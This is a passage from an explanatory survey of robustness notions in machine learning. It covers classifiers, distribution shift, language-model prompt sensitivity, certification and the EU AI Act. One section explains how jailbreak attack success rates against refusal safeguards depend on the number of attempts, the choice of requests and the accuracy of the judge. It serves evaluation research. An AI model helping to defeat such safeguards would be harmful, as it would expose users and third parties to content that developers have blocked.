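The type of limit can also decide which program looks better. Programs P and Q, introduced earlier, classify the same five patients correctly, with radii of 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 for P and 0.1, 0.2, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 for Q. With an individual limit of 0.3, P keeps 100% accuracy and Q keeps 60%. A shared budget of 0.3 per patient totals 1.5, which is enough to cause exactly three errors in Q, leaving 40% accuracy. The same budget causes three errors and a sixth of a fourth in P (a population can contain a fraction of a case), leaving 37%.

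Training against a shared budget and training against an individual limit can produce different classifiers. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for finite datasets, training with a small enough shared budget yields a classifier that makes the fewest errors and, among those that do, has the largest minimum margin. By contrast, any classifier whose margins all exceed ε satisfies an individual limit of ε, if the data allow such a classifier.

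In practice, training against the stronger adversary did not give a better defence. Staib and Jegelka trained networks on handwritten digits with several versions of the shared budget, then attacked each image separately. As p grew, the networks behaved more like adversarially trained ones, as the theory predicts, but ordinary adversarial training with a multi-step attack gave the lowest error. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their algorithm may not have found the optimum, or that a network trained against the stronger adversary may have a higher loss under the individual attack.

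Even with the right ball, a classifier with lower robust loss can have lower robust accuracy. Suppose there are two classes and no allowed change affects the classifiers' probabilities. One classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.501 in every case, so it is always right. Another gives it 0.499 in 99% of cases and 0.99 in the rest, so it is wrong 99% of the time. But the average cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is 0.691 for the first and 0.688 for the second, so minimising it would favour the second. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that such reversals are possible for every p and every positive radius. The rankings by robust loss and robust accuracy are certain to agree only if the loss is a positive multiple of the error count plus a constant for each class, which rules out cross-entropy and the hinge loss. They also found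 pairs of trained image networks for which their estimates of worst-case loss and worst-case error gave opposite rankings.

### Which inferences hold?

People often infer one kind of robustness from another. The table covers the most tempting of these inferences, and the arguments follow it. Here, s is the robust accuracy at ε.

| From | To | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy s at ε | Accuracy after each case moves by at most ε | Yes, at least s |
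| Robust accuracy s at ε | Accuracy after cases move by δ on average | Partly, at least s − δ/ε |
| Large radii | Accuracy in a population of different cases | No |
| Error rates e₁ and e₂ before and after a shift | Stable predictions for the same cases | Partly, at most e₁ + e₂ of them change |
| High accuracy after many shifts | Large radii | No |
| Robust training | A robust prediction for this patient | No |
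| Odds-ratio value | Radius | Only if the log-odds have a maximum slope |
| Radius | Odds-ratio value | Only if the log-odds have a minimum slope |

**From radii to accuracy under shift.** If every case moves by at most ε and keeps its true class, the cases counted in the robust accuracy are still classified correctly. The faulty instrument at A, which reads 0.5 too high, therefore can't reduce accuracy there below 0.691, and the actual figure was 0.812. If the cases instead move by δ on average, at most a share δ/ε of them can move further than ε, so accuracy is at least s − δ/ε. An average drift of 0.02 in the hospitals' scores leaves an accuracy of at least 0.766 − 0.02/0.5 = 0.726.

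Radii do not guarantee accuracy when the new population consists of different patients. A program that always predicts "healthy" has infinite radii, but its accuracy falls as the share of ill patients rises.

**From accuracy under shift to stable predictions.** A classifier can keep its accuracy while many of its individual predictions change. Suppose hospital A measures every patient again with a second instrument. Among ill patients and among healthy patients, the new readings have the same distribution as the first readings and are independent of them. Accuracy is 0.841 both times, but a patient's diagnosis changes whenever exactly one of the two diagnoses is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.841 × 0.159 = 0.267.

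If the true class stays the same, a prediction that changes can't be right both times, so the share of changed predictions is at most the sum of the two error rates. That limit is 32% for the two instruments. It is 2% for a classifier that is 99% accurate before and after the shift, so very high accuracy implies that most predictions stay the same.

Stable accuracy across populations doesn't imply large radii. Suppose the hospital program is changed so that it reverses its diagnosis whenever the score is an exact multiple of 0.01. With continuous scores, such a value has probability zero, so the change doesn't affect accuracy in any population with a smooth distribution of scores. But every score is within 0.005 of such a multiple, so the robust accuracy at ε = 0.005 is zero.

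Robust training does not guarantee a robust prediction for every patient. The hospital program's cut-off at zero is already the best single cut-off for robust accuracy at ε = 0.5, so robust optimisation could not improve it. But a patient with a score of 0.3 has a radius of only 0.3, which is less than ε.

**Between model error and input change.** The patients at A and B who changed places earlier show that neither measure determines the other. A limit on how quickly the log-odds change can connect them. Let r be the odds-ratio value, so that the log-odds of the predicted class against its closest rival are −ln(1 − r). The prediction can change only when the log-odds against some rival reach zero. If no log-odds change by more than L per unit of distance, then

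radius ≥ −ln(1 − r) / L

At hospital A the log-odds are 2x, so L = 2, which guarantees the patient with r = 0.865 a radius of 1.0, and this is her exact radius. But a single L for both hospitals would have to be 8, the slope at hospital B, and would guarantee her a radius of only 0.25.

The reverse inference, from the radius to r, requires the log-odds to rise by at least m per unit of distance from the boundary, which gives r ≥ 1 − e^(−m × radius). Without such a minimum, we can't infer anything about model error from the radius. For example, a program that reported a probability of illness of 0.51 for every positive score would give a patient with a score of 5 a radius of 5 but an odds-ratio value r of only 0.04.

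### When a radius limits the harm from noise

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as a lower bound on robustness to other disturbances. If the allowed changes include every form a disturbance can take, accuracy under the worst change can't exceed accuracy under the disturbance. The guarantee requires the true worst change or a proven bound on its effect, because an attack can miss adversarial examples.

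The radius alone gives only a weak guarantee against random noise. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of 10,000 features has a length close to 100σ, so it almost always stays within an ℓ2 radius of 1 only if σ is below about 0.01. If the decision boundary is flat, though, the probability that the noise changes the prediction is Φ(−1/σ), which is still only about 1% at σ = 0.43. Most of the protection against noise therefore comes from the shape of the boundary, while the radius measures only the distance to it.

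Fog, blur and changes in lighting are harder to cover. Brightening an image by a tenth of the full range changes every pixel by about 26/255, far beyond the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to include such changes would also contain images that show something else. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that most common corruptions still lack a mathematical description of the plausible changes, so there is no set over which to compute a worst case.

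### A common framework

Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, try to express many of these notions in one formula. They start with a kernel Q(·|x), which gives a probability distribution of altered inputs x′ for each input x. The basic robustness of the classifier f at x is the probability that its prediction stays the same:

ρ(x) = Q(f(x′) = f(x) | x)

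The score for the whole classifier is then

R = ∫ H(ρ(x)) G(x) dx

where H is an increasing function and G decides how much each input counts. For hospital A, let Q change the score by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5, with all amounts equally likely, and let G be the density of the patients' scores. If H(ρ) is 1 when ρ = 1 and 0 otherwise, R is the share of diagnoses that withstand every change of up to 0.5, which is 0.76. If H(ρ) = ρ, R is the average probability of surviving a random change, which is 0.94. Averaging the first version over all values of ε gives a mean radius. So one formula does connect the instance-level measures of input change to several of their classifier-level summaries.

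Two postulates underlie the framework. Robustness is separate from accuracy, so a classifier that always gives the same answer gets the highest robustness score. Robustness also does not depend on the algorithm used to measure it, so the success rate of an attack only estimates it.

Tibo and colleagues then show that if a classifier has accuracy α, and the kernel changes the true class with probability at most η and the prediction with probability δ, then the accuracy after the shift is at least α − η − δ. The faulty instrument at A doesn't change any patient's true class, so η = 0 and the bound is 0.841 − 0.121 = 0.720. This is tighter than the bound of 0.691 from robust accuracy because it uses the actual shift instead of the worst one.

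However, that application departs from their definitions, which take the true class to be the most probable class for the given features. By that definition, the hospital program is right at every score, so its accuracy is 100% both before and after the instrument fails. The definition suits clear photographs, where the image practically determines the class, but not patients from different classes whose scores overlap.

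Other notions in this comparison don't fit the formula. It keeps the classifier f fixed and changes only the inputs, so it can't represent errors in the learned distribution. The score adds up a separate term for each input, so it can't represent an adversary who divides one budget among cases. A kernel that replaces people at B with people at A can represent a change in the mix of patients, but ρ would then compare the diagnoses of two different people. The framework therefore unifies only measures of input change, although its title suggests a broader scope. Tibo and colleagues leave open how far robustness by one of their measures implies robustness by another, and acknowledge that their two training methods are not directly linked to the formal theory.

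### Do adversarially trained networks cope better with shifts?

No proof connects small adversarial changes to most real shifts, so researchers have to test the connection. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five collections of small medical images, once normally and once adversarially, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. They tested both versions on unaltered images and on images with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur, compression and altered contrast. The table gives balanced accuracy for two of the collections.

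| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, unaltered | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, unaltered | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 points in all five collections. It raised accuracy on corrupted images in all but one, a set of chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia. A hospital could use such figures to decide which version to buy. If its corrupted images resemble those in the test, the adversarially trained network makes fewer errors once more than about 37% of tissue slides, or 24% of retinal scans, are corrupted, which few hospitals would tolerate for long.

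The networks were not trained on corrupted images, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that adding such images to the training data could narrow the gap. They did not test natural shifts, such as images from another hospital.

A simple calculation shows why accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose 100 laboratory measurements each average +0.2 in ill patients and −0.2 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and vary independently. Each is nearly useless alone, but a program that classifies patients by the sum is 97.7% accurate. Another measurement averages +1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones, with the same standard deviation, and a program that uses only this one is 84.1% accurate. If every measurement can change by 0.2 in the worst direction, the first program's accuracy drops to 50%, because the change cancels the small average differences it relies on, while the second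 program's accuracy drops to 78.8%. Adversarial training stops a network from relying on weak signals like those 100 measurements.

Mouton and colleagues tested whether medical images contain such signals. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and then labelled it with that class. To a specialist, the images would look unchanged but wrongly labelled. A new network trained only on these images still reached 59% balanced accuracy on the original tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing. It must have learned from patterns that small changes can reverse.

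Ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy do not always conflict. For the hospital program, the same cut-off is best for ordinary accuracy and for robust accuracy at 0.5. In Bosman and colleagues' tests, a digit network's ordinary accuracy rose with adversarial training.

Milder adversarial training may offer a better compromise. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks trained against weak attacks often handled common corruptions better than those trained against strong ones, but were less robust to adversarial attacks. *Generalist++* (2025) reports results that partly fit this pattern. On severely corrupted small photographs in 100 classes, a large network was 42.1% accurate with standard adversarial training and 46.6% accurate with a version of the TRADES method that gave the adversarial part of the loss a low weight. The gap was under three points with a smaller network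 and almost zero with only ten classes. These comparisons are between adversarially trained networks, so they don't measure the benefit over ordinary training.

Evidence on natural shifts is more mixed. In 2020, Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation between resistance to attacks and effective robustness on newly collected photographs. Outside image recognition, *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit.

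Adversarial training can make a network perform worse under distribution shift if the training data contain a spurious correlation. Earlier work found that it can increase the network's reliance on the misleading feature. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analyse when this happens in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. Their explanation depends on how easily each feature separates the classes.

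Suppose a faint sign of disease on an X-ray averages +1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones. The mark left by a portable machine, which is used for nearly all the ill patients, averages +2 in ill patients and −2 in healthy ones. Both features have a standard deviation of 1. The best linear classifier gives the mark about twice the weight of the sign of disease. An attack that moves each feature by 0.5 toward the wrong diagnosis reduces the averages to ±0.5 for the sign of disease and ±1.5 for the mark, so a classifier trained on the altered images gives the mark three times the weight of the sign of disease. If the sign of disease were the clearer feature, training against the same attack would shift weight toward it instead.

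Wang and colleagues also find that when the correlation in the training data is only moderate, training against ℓ∞ changes reduces reliance on the misleading feature under a wide range of conditions. They confirm these results on artificial data drawn from normal distributions, both for a simplified two-stage procedure and for standard adversarial training. On real X-rays, a developer would rarely know which feature the network finds easier to use, so the only reliable check is a test on patients without the misleading pattern.

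## Do the same distinctions hold for language models?

The classifiers discussed so far take numbers or images and output one of a few classes, whereas a large language model takes a text prompt and produces text. A stable answer still differs from stable average performance, but the definitions need some changes.

Suppose doctors at hospital A ask a language model whether a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, can take ibuprofen. The usual answer is no, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. "Is ibuprofen safe for someone on warfarin?" asks the same thing, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure the distance between the two prompts. Counting edits is unreliable because adding "not" is a single edit that changes the question, while a rewording that keeps the meaning may take many. Another option is to convert each sentence into a list of numbers and measure the distance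 between the lists. *NLP Verification* (2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of that numerical space and the meanings of sentences. Hornischer suggests treating synonymous prompts as similar, but someone still has to judge which prompts are synonymous.

Comparing outputs also takes judgement, because a person or a second model has to recognise that "No" and "Avoid it, because of the bleeding risk" are the same answer. A language model also usually picks its words partly at random. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software draws from these probabilities, so each prompt has a distribution of answers.

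For a language model, instance-level robustness is how stable the answer to one question is when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Classifier-level robustness is how accurate the model is on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, across different prompt wordings and formats.

### Equal averages, different answers

Suppose the hospital tests a model on 300 medical questions, each in two wordings.

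| | Second wording right | Second wording wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording right | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| First wording wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 300 |

Accuracy is 66.7% under both wordings, but a third of the answers are right under one wording and wrong under the other, and the model gets only half of the questions right both times. The two error rates add up to two thirds, so the limit given earlier would have allowed even more such differences.

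In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had a model reword questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, and kept only rewordings that differed enough from the original and passed two automatic checks that the meaning was the same. They then ran 13 models with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy over all wordings was mostly within five points of accuracy on the original wording. The table gives four of their findings. "Changed" is the share of questions whose most common result over all wordings differed from the result for the original, and "mixed" is the share with more than one result.

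| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common result | Changed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, MATH-500 | 58.9% | 54.3% | 23.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.6% | 21.8% | 47.2% |

GPT-4o's answers changed from right to wrong on as many mathematics problems as from wrong to right. GPT-4.1 was 94% accurate on school mathematics, but it got at least 15% of the problems wrong in one or more wordings.

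The last row should be read differently because the factual benchmarks count "not attempted" as a third result, besides right and wrong. Qwen-3 1.7B was right so rarely that at most 1.7% of the questions can have moved into or out of "right". Nearly all of its changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which matters to a doctor but is not a loss of knowledge.

Imperfect rewordings may explain some of the mixed results. In a check of about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed 92% to 98% of the time with the filter's verdict that the two questions were equivalent. If each question had five rewordings and 3% of rewordings changed the meaning, 14% of questions would have at least one faulty rewording, close to GPT-4.1's 15%. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter filtering did not change their conclusions.

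### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from crude scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if it has an unexpected form. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. (The paper gives the new range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

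Hua and colleagues' evidence is convincing for averages. But they also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and only 73% of questions were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. They present this as a sign of minimal variation, yet about a quarter of the questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, agreement was 52%. It was highest, at 88%, on SimpleQA, where the graded answers came from GPT-4.1-mini. Faghih and colleagues found that this model answered only 16% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so much of the agreement probably comes from questions it got wrong under every template.

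In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) also included typing errors, extra spaces and other surface changes. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level change, such as a typing error, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Rewording by another model lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. Both models now have successors. Among six open models, a single type of change altered the ranking in 63% of comparisons.

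To separate hard questions from unstable ones, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of correctness into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, D is the question, and P is the prompt version. The first part measures how much average correctness differs between questions, and the second measures how much correctness varies between prompt versions of the same question. In the 300-question example, the total variance is 0.222 and the second part is 0.083, so wording accounts for 37.5% of the variance although it has no effect on accuracy.

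Romanou and colleagues found that this share was about half for most open models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. The share can be large even when wording affects few answers. If a model is always right on 98% of questions and right under only one of two wordings on the other 2%, wording still accounts for about half of the variance, because the total variance is small.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

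Two wordings can produce different results by chance. If a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.9 under either wording, running each once will give one right and one wrong answer 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore requires the effect of rewording to exceed the variation from repeating the same prompt. Switching off random sampling reduces this variation, but *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites evidence that outputs from hosted services can still vary under settings that should make them deterministic. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they treat the share they attribute to wording as an upper bound.

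How much answers vary between runs of the same prompt depends on the model. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports ten runs of the same prompts with little randomness. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on two survey questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and 0.77. In tests of models that call software tools, *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that rewording the prompt changed results more than repeating the same prompt did.

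In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure variation between repeated runs task by task, but measure the effect of rewording only on overall accuracy. They study agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps. For repeated runs, they calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of successful runs, and average over tasks. A task the agent completes in half of its runs scores 0, one it completes in nine out of ten scores 0.64, and one it always fails scores 1. For rewording, they divide accuracy on the reworded prompts by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. The model in the 300-question example would score 1 for robustness to rewording.

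### How to read an attack success rate

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and testers try to get past these safeguards. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the testers succeed. It resembles one minus robust accuracy, but robust accuracy is defined for a fixed set of changes to each input. The attack success rate also depends on which requests the testers chose, how much information they had, how much effort they put in, and how many attempts they made.

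Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much the number of attempts matters. If one attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each response succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one of K = 392 responses succeeds is 98%. The value 392 comes from a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The first rate used the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second used a single response.

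Two language models with the same average success rate for one attempt can have very different rates over many attempts. Suppose every request to one model succeeds with probability 0.02 on each attempt, independently, while another model always complies with 2% of requests and never with the rest. Both have a success rate of 2% for one attempt, but with 50 attempts per request the first model's rate rises to 64% and the second's stays at 2%. A developer who wants to know what a persistent attacker could achieve therefore needs the success probability for each request.

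The share of questions that a language model answers correctly under every wording also depends on which wordings are tested, as does the share it answers correctly under at least one. Adding wordings can never raise the first share or lower the second, so results are comparable only if the sets of wordings are comparable.

A measured attack success rate can also be wrong because of the requests or the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a benchmark had listed as violations of a developer's rules on political activity, and considered only one a clear violation and two clearly permitted. In their example of a faulty judge, attacks actually succeed half the time on each of two models. For the first model, the judge identifies 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, which gives a rate of 46%. For the second, it identifies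 90% and wrongly counts 30%, which gives 60%. The second model therefore looks much less safe, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise separates choices about attempts from the accuracy of the judge.

An attack that is correctly judged to have succeeded proves that the safeguards can fail on that request. A low attack success rate proves much less, because a tester with more time or skill might have succeeded, as with attacks on image classifiers.

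### Which guarantees carry over

Statistical guarantees for a stated population also apply directly to language models. *Lumos* (2025) describes how to draw prompts at random from a declared distribution, count the acceptable responses and calculate a confidence interval for the true rate. The result does not cover prompts from another distribution, such as those an attacker would write, just as a test on randomly chosen patients does not cover patients from another population.

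Randomised smoothing carries over to text if two inputs count as similar when they differ by a limited number of edits. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies text classifiers against such edits, and *CluCERT* (2025) adapts smoothing to the replacement of words by synonyms. But a certificate covering any single inserted word would guarantee the same prediction after the insertion of "not", which may change the correct answer. It would not cover a faithful rewording that needs ten edits. None of these methods guarantees the same prediction under every rewording that keeps the meaning, because nobody can specify the full set of such rewordings.

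The randomness of a language model's output raises a separate problem. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one generally cannot calculate the exact probability of a harmful response, because there are too many possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible responses of 32 tokens. Sampling typically gives a lower bound of zero on this probability when harmful responses are very rare.

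*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates guaranteed bounds instead. Its program starts with an empty response and repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished one by every possible next token. A fixed test checks each finished response. Suppose the responses that pass have a total probability of 0.62, those that fail 0.13, and those still unresolved 0.25. The probability of passing is then between 0.62 and 0.87. If the hospital requires 0.9, the program has proved that this prompt falls short without examining the unresolved responses.

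With a threshold of 0.9, they tested five open models on 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. The program proved Gemma-3-12B below the threshold on 281 prompts and above it on one, and could not decide the other 18. On prompts for writing secure code, it left 124 undecided for the same model. Responses had at most 32 tokens, and each prompt took about two minutes. The method needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's service. Each bound holds for one exact prompt and must be recalculated for any rewording.

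### What Hornischer's notion would require

Hornischer's probabilistic notion also applies to language models, but the probability comes from sampling responses instead of from noise in the input. In Hornischer's example, a prompt asks for an interesting fact about Paris, and the model responds that Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower. Mentioning Paris is robust if the probability that a response to this prompt mentions it is above the threshold, again say 0.7. Applying the notion requires fixing the prompt, the property, the sampling method and the threshold. For short responses, Wadhwa and colleagues' program would prove that the condition holds if it gave a lower bound above the threshold.

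A property can be robust in this sense and still be missing from a given response. If the model advises against ibuprofen with probability 0.95, the advice is robust, but one doctor in twenty gets different advice.

The example also covers only one wording. Averaging over rewordings, much as average-case robustness averages over noise around one input, would extend it but could hide a wording that usually fails. Suppose the model gives the right advice with probability 0.95 under nine of ten equally common wordings and 0.1 under the tenth. The average is 0.865, well above 0.7, though a doctor who uses the tenth wording usually gets the wrong advice. Requiring the model to pass on every wording would expose such failures, but only for the wordings tested.

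Hornischer points to a further difficulty with any threshold below 1, known from the lottery paradox. Several statements can each pass the threshold even though their combination fails it. Suppose a model summarises a patient's record in ten statements, each independently correct with probability 0.95. Every statement passes a threshold of 0.7, but the summary as a whole does not, because the probability that all ten are correct is only 0.60.

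## How does the shared word mislead, and how can a robustness claim be stated precisely?

Statisticians, engineers and philosophers used the word "robust" long before machine-learning researchers adopted it. The fields differed on what should stay the same and what might change, and some of those differences remain in today's terminology.

### What each field meant

George Box is usually credited with introducing the word "robust" into statistics, in 1953. Many statistical tests assume normally distributed data, and Box called a test robust if it still worked when that assumption was false. Tests that compare averages were usually robust, but a standard test for comparing variances was not. If the data have somewhat heavy tails (an excess kurtosis of 1, where a normal distribution has 0), the variance test raises a false alarm about 11% of the time when it is designed to do so 5% of the time,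 and larger samples don't help.

Peter Huber gave the subject a mathematical theory in 1964. He assumed that a share ε of the data comes from another, unknown distribution, and looked for the estimate of an average whose worst-case variance was smallest. If 10% of the ill patients' scores at hospital A are arbitrary errors, the mean of those scores can take any value, but the median can move by at most 0.14. Robustness quantification uses the same kind of contamination, but requires one patient's predicted class, rather than an estimate about a population, to withstand it.

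Control engineers design a controller from a mathematical model of a machine, and call it robust if it also works on machines that differ from the model. Suppose a controller adjusts an incubator once a minute, using enough power to remove half of the temperature error according to the model. If the heater is really g times as strong as the model assumes, each step multiplies the error by 1 − g/2. The error shrinks towards zero if g is between 0 and 4. But at g = 3.9, the temperature swings to the other side of its target every minute and the error shrinks by only 5%. Engineers therefore distinguish robust stability from robust performance.

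Operations researchers use "robust" in two ways. In robust optimisation, it describes a decision whose worst outcome over an uncertainty set is the best available. Since 1968, Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues have also used it for a first decision that leaves many good later choices open. In this second sense, leasing a laboratory analyser for a year may be more robust than buying the analyser with the best worst-case speed.

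In philosophy of science, robustness is a property of a result. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a conclusion deserves more trust if several models reach it from different simplifying assumptions. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". William Wimsatt later extended the idea from models to other independent means of detecting something, such as different experiments. Freiesleben and Grote describe the usual analysis as collecting diverse models that predict the same result, looking for a structure they share, and concluding that the result will hold wherever that structure does, other things being equal. In their example from climate science, many models include warming by greenhouse gases, which supports the view that these gases cause real warming.

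Machine-learning researchers usually do the reverse and test one model under many conditions. Freiesleben and Grote observe that researchers who have several good models tend to merge them into an ensemble rather than examine what the models have in common. The two approaches can give different results for the same patient. The three thrombosis models ranked patients equally well but disagreed about whether one patient was a suspected case. Her classification fails Levins's test, even if no small change in her features would alter any one model's prediction. Agreement among the three would also have been weak evidence, because they had all learned from the same patients and the same six facts.

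In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see can make image networks err, and "robust" soon became a common word in machine learning. Yet Freiesleben and Grote found no entry for robustness in the indexes of three influential textbooks, the latest from 2016. According to Tamponi and colleagues, researchers in computer vision alone have used the word for resistance to attacks, accuracy on corrupted images, generalisation to new domains and even plain accuracy on a held-out test set, which involves no change at all.

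### Global, certified and ε

"Global" can refer to the model, the inputs or the test set. De Bock and colleagues' *Global Sensitivity Analysis* changes all of a model's probabilities at once, and Detavernier and De Bock's "global robustness metric" contaminates the whole joint distribution. Each produces a number for one prediction. Researchers who verify neural networks use "global robustness" for a property of every possible input, and others use it for a result on a test set.

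With scores rounded to one decimal, the patient at hospital A with x = 1.0 has a global robustness, as Detavernier and De Bock define it, of 0.0085. At ε = 0.5, a verifier would find that the program is not globally robust, and a test on patients would give a robust accuracy of 77%.

The word "local" is also ambiguous. In verification it refers to the ball around one input, while in Detavernier and De Bock's work it refers to contaminating each factor of the model separately.

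"Certified" can describe one prediction, as when Cohen and colleagues certify a radius around a photograph, or a score, such as certified accuracy. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test cases that the classifier gets right and for which some method has proved robustness at ε. No method proves robustness in every case where it holds, so the score depends on the method as well as the classifier.

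The hospital program, written as a network with two hidden units, shows how large the effect can be. Interval bound propagation can certify a diagnosis of "ill" only when the score is more than three times ε. At ε = 0.5, it certifies correct diagnoses for only 23% of ill patients. Negative scores set both units to zero, so the method loses no precision there and certifies correct diagnoses for 77% of healthy patients. The program's certified accuracy is 50%. Linear bounds raise it to 77%, the true robust accuracy, without any change to the program.

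Regulators use "certified" in yet another way. Tamponi and colleagues explain that, under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk product must pass a conformity assessment to carry the CE mark. A product could pass without anyone computing a robustness radius for any of its predictions.

The symbol ε is equally ambiguous. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) uses it for the radius of a ball around one input, its usual meaning in work on adversarial examples. In Huber's work and in robustness quantification, ε is a share of probability. In distributionally robust optimisation, it is often the radius of a ball of distributions. The hospital program starts with an accuracy of 0.909, and the table gives the lowest accuracy it can have when ε = 0.1.

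| Meaning of ε = 0.1 | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each patient's score may move by up to 0.1 | 0.890 |
| Any other patients may replace a tenth of the population | 0.818 |
| Scores may move by 0.1 on average (1-Wasserstein ball) | 0.669 |

The second row assumes that the program misdiagnoses every one of the new patients. In the third row, the patients share one budget.

### Robustness in the EU AI Act

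European Union law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them robust. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers that break their obligations risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 1 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. Under paragraph 4, systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", and may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by outsiders to alter a system's behaviour, and treats adversarial examples and poisoned training data as matters of cybersecurity.

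Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraph 4 as covering what the research literature calls non-adversarial robustness, and paragraph 5 as covering adversarial robustness. On this reading, adversarial robustness, the subject that made "robustness" a common word in machine learning, mostly falls under the Act's term "cybersecurity".

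On this reading, the cause of a change decides which paragraph applies. If a faulty instrument at hospital A adds 0.5 to a patient's score, the paragraph on robustness applies, but if an intruder adds the 0.5, the one on cybersecurity does, even though the patient's robustness radius is the same in both cases. A change in the mix of patients fits neither paragraph neatly because it involves neither a fault nor an attack, although paragraph 1 also requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lives.

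Other writers divide Article 15 differently. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists adversarial attacks among the risks under "technical robustness and safety". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness as the ability to keep working when people deliberately try to subvert a system's safeguards, although a footnote notes that the paper covers non-adversarial robustness elsewhere. A provider who asks two advisers for "the Article 15 robustness evidence" could receive a plan for sensor faults from one and a plan for attacks from the other.

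The article also sets two standards, "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible", and Nolte and colleagues discuss the difference. The choice between them matters when greater robustness reduces accuracy. In Mouton and colleagues' tests on retinal scans, adversarial training made a network much more accurate on corrupted images but less accurate on unaltered ones. "As resilient as possible" seems to favour the adversarially trained network, but under "appropriate" one could argue that a clinic with good cameras should use the network trained without adversarial training.

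Article 15 doesn't bind anyone yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and, as the National Law Review reports, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

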